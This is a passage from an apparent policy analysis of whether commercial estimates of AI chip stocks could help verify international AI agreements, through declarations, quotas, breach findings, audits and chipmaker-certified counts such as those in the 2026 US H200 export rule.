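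Estimates could be more useful once inspectors have chosen a site. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector who knows only roughly how many chips a site should hold can still notice that the building is too small for them. Suppose a company had 200,000 Nvidia B200s according to a commercial estimate, but its only declared data centre had 100 megawatts for computing, enough for about 48,000. Even if the true number were half the estimate, the inspector would still have good reason to ask where the other chips were.

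### Checking a declaration

To check a declaration, the treaty body would compare the state's total with the firm's estimate. It would need the same definitions it would need to ask a question, and it would need to know how large the firm's errors usually are, since an honest declaration will rarely match an estimate exactly.

The treaty body would also need to know whether the firm had used the declaration in its estimate. Analysts adjust their estimates when better numbers appear, as Epoch AI did when it chose Hopper prices partly to take account of Jensen Huang's count. If states published their declarations, commercial analysts would reasonably adjust to those too, and their estimates would then tend to agree with the declarations even if the declarations were false. In the first year, the treaty body could avoid this by buying the estimates before it released any declarations. In later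 years it would have to ask firms to keep a version of their estimates that ignored declared figures, and it couldn't tell whether they had done so without seeing the model.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions a similar test, in which economists compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. Anyone with both sets of figures can repeat that comparison and dispute how it was done, but a state faced with a confidential chip count could dispute only the result.

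### Setting a baseline or a quota

If a treaty used an estimate to set a quota, any error in the estimate would change how many chips a state could legally own. Suppose a treaty froze China's computing capacity at its level at the end of 2025. Using ChinaTalk's median estimates, the limit would be 1.36 million H100-equivalents without smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, or 2.84 million with them. Negotiators can choose between these definitions because ChinaTalk published the components of its total. If they adopted a total with a confidential breakdown, they might not know whether it included smuggled or rented chips.

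Corrections to the estimates would also cause problems for a quota. If a treaty had allowed a country 5% of Epoch AI's world total, the removal of Oracle's million double-counted H100-equivalents would have cut the country's allowance by 50,000, and it might have had to switch off chips that were previously legal. Epoch AI explained the change, so the country could have checked it. With a confidential model, the country couldn't tell whether a revision corrected a mistake or changed a definition. For a quota, the treaty body would therefore need the whole calculation, fixed definitions and a rule for revisions.

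The published proposals start by counting actual chips rather than relying on commercial estimates. Under the draft agreement, each state would have 120 days to find and list every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise suggests locating chips at one point in time, either through declarations and inspections or at the factories, and monitoring them from then on.

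A treaty's opening count of existing chips would be hard to check, since chips sold before the treaty have no treaty records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors who track every new chip need to search for hidden ones only when a state joins. Commercial estimates of past shipments could therefore be most useful in a treaty's first months, when they could help inspectors check the opening declarations without becoming the baseline.

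### Proving a breach

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate can produce as many false alarms as true ones when few states cheat. Suppose that 20 states belong to a treaty and one of them hides enough chips for the test to detect it 95% of the time. Each year the test produces an average of 0.95 true alarms and 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 false ones, so an alarm has a 50% chance of being right, not 95%.

If the test has a false-alarm rate of 1% and violations are large enough for it to catch 95% of them, one alarm in six would be false. This calculation assumes the treaty body knows how large the firm's errors are. It can't know this if it has never seen the firm's model or a record of its past results.

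To accuse a state based on an estimate, the treaty body would have to examine every important input and let the state contest it. Even then, the estimate could show only that chips were missing from the declarations. A working chip in an undeclared building, with a serial number missing from the state's register, would be much better evidence. Inspectors might use an estimate to help find such a chip, but they would no longer need the estimate once they had the chip.

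### What the published proposals rely on

The main proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on states listing their chips and inspectors checking the lists. Under the draft agreement, each state would submit a register of the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips in its clusters, and their serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until the treaty body had certified its destruction. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factories that make their memory and processors to the data centre that installs them. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

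Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They would rather follow chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run across many small sites.

Much of this is modelled on nuclear treaties. States without nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors then measure it (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Under some of their treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the number, type and location of the weapons being limited, then checked with satellites and site visits.

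Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods, including satellite images, whistleblowers, financial records and inspections of chip factories to count their output. Their use of customs data is the closest to a commercial shipment estimate, though the figures come from governments' own import and export records. If a region imported far more AI chips than its declared data centres needed, they would treat the surge as a sign of a violation. A state could evade this check by making its own chips or using old ones.

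Avellar and Grunewald's paper is about American export controls, though they think the same methods could help to monitor an international agreement. They suggest following a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records. They also discuss random return requests. An owner would receive the serial number of one chip and have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a share p of the registered chips had gone missing, the chance that n requests would include at least one of them is:

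Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips were missing, 59 requests would give a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If 1% were missing, the same chance would take 299 requests. For a large stock, the number of requests needed barely depends on how many chips the owner has. A commercial estimate would need a standard error of about 1.5% to detect a 5% shortfall as reliably. But requests can only test registered chips, so they would never reveal unregistered smuggled chips or an unregistered secret production line.

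The proposals give market estimates very little to do:

| Proposal | Role of market estimates |
|---|---|
| Baker | The executive summary mentions none |
| Wasil and colleagues | None of the ten methods depends on them |
| Scher and Thiergart | The executive summary mentions none |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | No formal role, but "open-source intelligence" could include them |
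| Avellar and Grunewald | None; inspectors compare chips with export and inventory records |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | An outside count gives a rough limit on the size of a hidden cluster |

The draft agreement also supports its case for monitoring the black market with an outside estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s have already been smuggled into China. The estimate can justify monitoring, but its range is too wide to serve as a limit.

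Commercial estimates may be more useful before a treaty exists. The draft's early steps include finding out where the world's AI chips are and how production flows between countries. Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and he recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments can quickly strengthen. A government at that stage would have no registers or inspectors abroad, so a paid estimate could be one of the better figures available.

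### An outside count as an upper limit

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the draft agreement and the papers by Wasil and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart. They sorted the proposed methods into categories, none of which is for market estimates, but they used a market estimate in their own analysis to work out how large a hidden cluster could be.

Koopmanschap and Barten start with Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch AI had traced to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China. The rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. No hidden cluster could then be much larger than that.

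This is a sensible use of an estimate because it doesn't accuse anyone. But the limit is less firm than it looks, because the 20.2 million figure is probably in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. It matches Epoch AI's estimate of total computing capacity. A million H100-equivalents would be only about 400,000 B200s, so an inspector looking for a million physical chips could be looking for far too many.

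The limit is also a small difference between two large estimates, so if Epoch AI's world total were 10% too low, another two million H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for and the limit would triple. Tracing capacity to a company doesn't mean that anyone has seen the chips, since Epoch AI's ownership figures rest partly on other analysts' estimates. The calculation also assumes that known owners aren't hiding anything, but a state that wanted a secret cluster might well ask one of its large cloud companies to supply the chips.

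Koopmanschap and Barten call the limit of one million H100-equivalents rough. They conclude that satellites can usually find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide it, but they can't rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The limit is at least ten times too high to help with hidden sites of that size.

### The case against acting on hidden methods

The argument against using confidential figures is that the treaty body would be acting on evidence that neither it nor the accused state could test. A state should be able to answer the evidence against it, but it can't answer a calculation it can't see. The people who supplied the inputs may have lied or come under pressure. The firm that sells the figures has to obey the laws of its own country, which may be a party to the dispute, and it can revise the figures or stop selling them.

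Epoch AI's double count of Oracle's chips shows why it matters if an accused country can't answer the charge. If a confidential model had contained the same mistake, the treaty body might have accused the United States of hiding a million H100-equivalents. American officials couldn't have disproved this by opening data centres, because the chips could always have been alleged to be in another building. Only someone who could read the calculation would have noticed that it counted Oracle's chips twice.

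The best evidence that a treaty body could act on figures it cannot inspect is that the IAEA uses information from sources far more secretive than a research firm. Baker explains that national intelligence agencies voluntarily give the IAEA tips about undeclared nuclear sites. The IAEA analyses these alongside its own information to identify suspect sites, then investigates them. It investigates much more often in countries that have signed an Additional Protocol, which makes such visits politically easier. Wasil and colleagues add that the agency routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what states have told it and to plan inspections.

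A treaty body could treat commercial estimates as a reason to look for its own evidence, as the IAEA can with tips from intelligence agencies. If the IAEA bases its findings on what inspectors see at the site, the state under investigation doesn't need to know how an agency obtained the tip. The state can dispute the inspectors' measurements and offer its own explanation.

Refusing such information would also be risky. The IAEA's early system focused on declared sites and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the agency then began to consider a broad range of information about each state's nuclear capabilities when deciding what to inspect. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, although they have faced only a few known attempts at serious violations.

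The comparison with nuclear inspections supports using estimates to decide what to ask a country, but not to set quotas or prove breaches. Shipment estimates also give inspectors less to act on than intelligence about nuclear sites, because they don't identify a location, as intelligence often does. Even a tip about a particular place may not be enough. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium, and North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

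### Misleading the analysts

A treaty would give governments a new reason to interfere with analysts' sources. A government that had declared too few chips could tell its server makers to give analysts low numbers, or threaten employees who gave accurate ones. If the analysts kept their sources secret, the treaty body might not know that most of them worked for companies under that government's control. The resulting estimate would be worse than none, because it would match the false declaration and make inspectors less suspicious.

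A government's false figures would still have to agree with evidence it doesn't control. A Chinese server maker could understate its output, but it couldn't change Samsung's records of memory sales or TSMC's records of packaging. This check works best on states that buy most of their parts abroad, and it would work less well on China as its own factories supply more of the dies and memory in Huawei's chips.

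The treaty could also give people with inside knowledge a better way to report it. The draft agreement would protect employees, contractors and suppliers who reported hidden chips or false declarations. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from speaking and offer them asylum. Inspectors could question these people directly, which they can't do with an analyst's anonymous contact. But the protections cover reports of violations, so they might not help someone who simply told an analyst how many racks a factory had built that month.

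### Firms under one country's laws

China would have reason to distrust an accusation based on an American or Taiwanese firm's figures, as would the United States if the figures came from a Chinese firm. A government might also order a firm under its control to hand over information about the treaty body's work or to stop supplying the body with figures.

The draft agreement would address this kind of distrust by having the United States and China each run their own verification programme, and by requiring the treaty body to give both countries all the information it received or produced. Either country could then compare an American firm's estimate with its own intelligence and explain where it disagreed.

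Licences for commercial estimates usually ban buyers from sharing the reports. If the treaty body bought an estimate on those terms, it would have to break either the licence or its duty to share information with both countries, so it would need to negotiate the right to share it before buying. A firm might charge much more for a licence that let both governments read its work, especially if some of its other customers were companies in those countries.

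### Revised and discontinued products

Firms should revise their estimates when they find mistakes, so revision by itself is not a reason to reject a figure. But revisions can make it hard to compare one year with another. If a firm changes what it counts as a server, its estimates could appear to show a surge in chips, and a state could appear to have broken a limit when only the counting method had changed. The treaty body can partly deal with this by keeping every edition of the estimates and treating a revised figure as a reason to inquire further.

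A treaty body couldn't do much if a company stopped publishing estimates the body relied on. Omdia's later free publications, for example, have not updated its 2024 table of Hopper buyers. A body that needed such a table every year would have to find another supplier, whose figures might not be comparable.

### Review by agreed auditors

Auditors could read a firm's model without making it public. The treaty body and the accused state would both have to trust them, so they could be chosen under the draft agreement's rule for challenge inspections, which requires both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the American government accredit private auditors for chip exports, which it does not yet do, and have those who review customer checks follow a standard report template.

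A standard report on a chip estimate could list the products and units in the count, the firm's past errors, and the number of separate contacts behind each important input. It could say, for instance, that the firm's packaging figure came from two people at the same company. The report would not name the sources, but inspectors would learn that one mistaken or dishonest company could make the whole estimate wrong.

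An auditor who sees only code numbers for the firm's contacts can't be sure that two of them are different people. But if the auditor sees names, a state that helped choose the auditor might learn which of its citizens had been talking to analysts. The firm could let auditors see names only for contacts outside the accused state, but then auditors couldn't confirm the identities of the contacts inside it, whom its government could most easily pressure.

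An audit, like the reviews of oil-price agencies, could show that a firm followed its method, but not that the information a factory gave it was accurate. An audited estimate would be much more useful for checking a declaration, though it would still not prove a breach.

### Several suppliers

Using several firms would make the treaty body less dependent on any one of them, but states might try to remove firms whose figures they disliked, as OPEC's members have done. Published selection rules could make that harder. The treaty body could appoint firms for three years, to match the review conferences in the draft agreement, and dismiss them early only for reasons it had set out in advance, such as late delivery. It should choose firms that use different kinds of evidence and work under different governments. It should publish each firm's figure as well as the average, or at least give them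 to every member state.

A simple rule would be to question a state only if its declaration were lower than every firm's estimate. If four firms are each as likely to estimate too high as too low, and their errors are independent, all four will be too high about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). An honest state would face a needless question about once in 16 years. If the errors follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5, all four will be too high 20% of the time, or once in five years. That rate would be tolerable if the treaty body only asked questions, but far too high if it made accusations. The body also couldn't measure the correlation without seeing how the firms worked.

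### Contracts for continuity

A contract could deal with many of the problems of revised and discontinued products. The firm could promise to:

- deliver its figures on fixed dates
- deposit a copy of the working model with each edition
- run the old and new methods side by side for a year after any major change
- give a year's notice before ending the product
- let the treaty body show the figures to a state that they concerned

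The deposited model would matter most if the firm closed or a government stopped it from working with the treaty body. Inspectors would still have the formulas and the historical data, but not the firm's contacts, so the inputs would soon be out of date. A contract can't force an employee in a memory factory to keep talking to an analyst, so the treaty body should avoid making any obligation depend on a single commercial product.

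### Counts certified by chipmakers

The treaty body could avoid many of these difficulties by requiring chipmakers to certify how many chips they had sold and to whom. The American government required certified counts in January 2026, when it set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 to China. The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed export licensing policy so that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would consider applications for chips such as the H200 case by case.

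The rule covers chips below two limits, one on memory bandwidth and the other on total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security set the TPP limit at 21,000. TPP multiplies a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. At 8 bits the H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, 1,979 trillion operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

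The number of chips that may go to China depends on the applicant's own count. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that an applicant must state how many units have shipped in the United States. It must also certify, with evidence, that the total TPP exported to China and Macau is less than half the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the cap as applying to each product separately. Since every H200 has the same TPP, the rule allows roughly one H200 for China for every two shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

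Outsiders have to estimate what this allows. CNAS (2026) used an estimate that Nvidia had sold two million H200s in total and assumed that 85% had gone to American customers:

2 million × 85% × 50% = 850,000 H200s for China

The rule counts only chips for use in the United States, however, and American companies also run data centres abroad. If they had sent a quarter of their H200s to other countries, the limit would fall to about 640,000. Nvidia should have better records of its sales than CNAS does, although it may not know where every customer installed its chips.

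The bureau can see exports to China in mandatory electronic filings, but sales within the United States don't require an export filing. The US total, the less certain half of the comparison, therefore depends on the applicant's evidence, and a company that wants to export more has a reason to overstate it. Every 100,000 chips added to that total would allow another 50,000 to go to China. The rule requires independent testing, but the tests cover the chips' performance and security, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

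A treaty could improve on this by requiring serial numbers and collecting counts from several companies along the supply chain. Suppose Nvidia certified that it had shipped three million B300s in a year. Each contains eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so they would have used 24 million. If the memory makers certified that they had delivered 26 million stacks for those chips, inspectors would look for the other two million in Nvidia's stock and in its records of failed packages. If inspectors couldn't account for them, Nvidia or its suppliers might have made up to 250,000 more B300s than Nvidia had certified. To hide those chips, Nvidia would need false records from several memory makers in different countries.

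Certified counts would still leave gaps. Nvidia is subject to American law, just as American research firms are, and Huawei is subject to Chinese law, so each government would want to check the other's companies. Unaudited totals, such as those from the CFC producers' accountants, guarantee little. A certificate of sale also can't show whether the buyer later resold the chip. Commercial estimates would remain useful for chipmakers that hadn't agreed to certify anything, and as an outside check on those that had. If SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had shipped 800,000 chips and Huawei certified 500,000, inspectors would have a reason to ask Huawei for its production records, even if SemiAnalysis never explained how it reached its figure.
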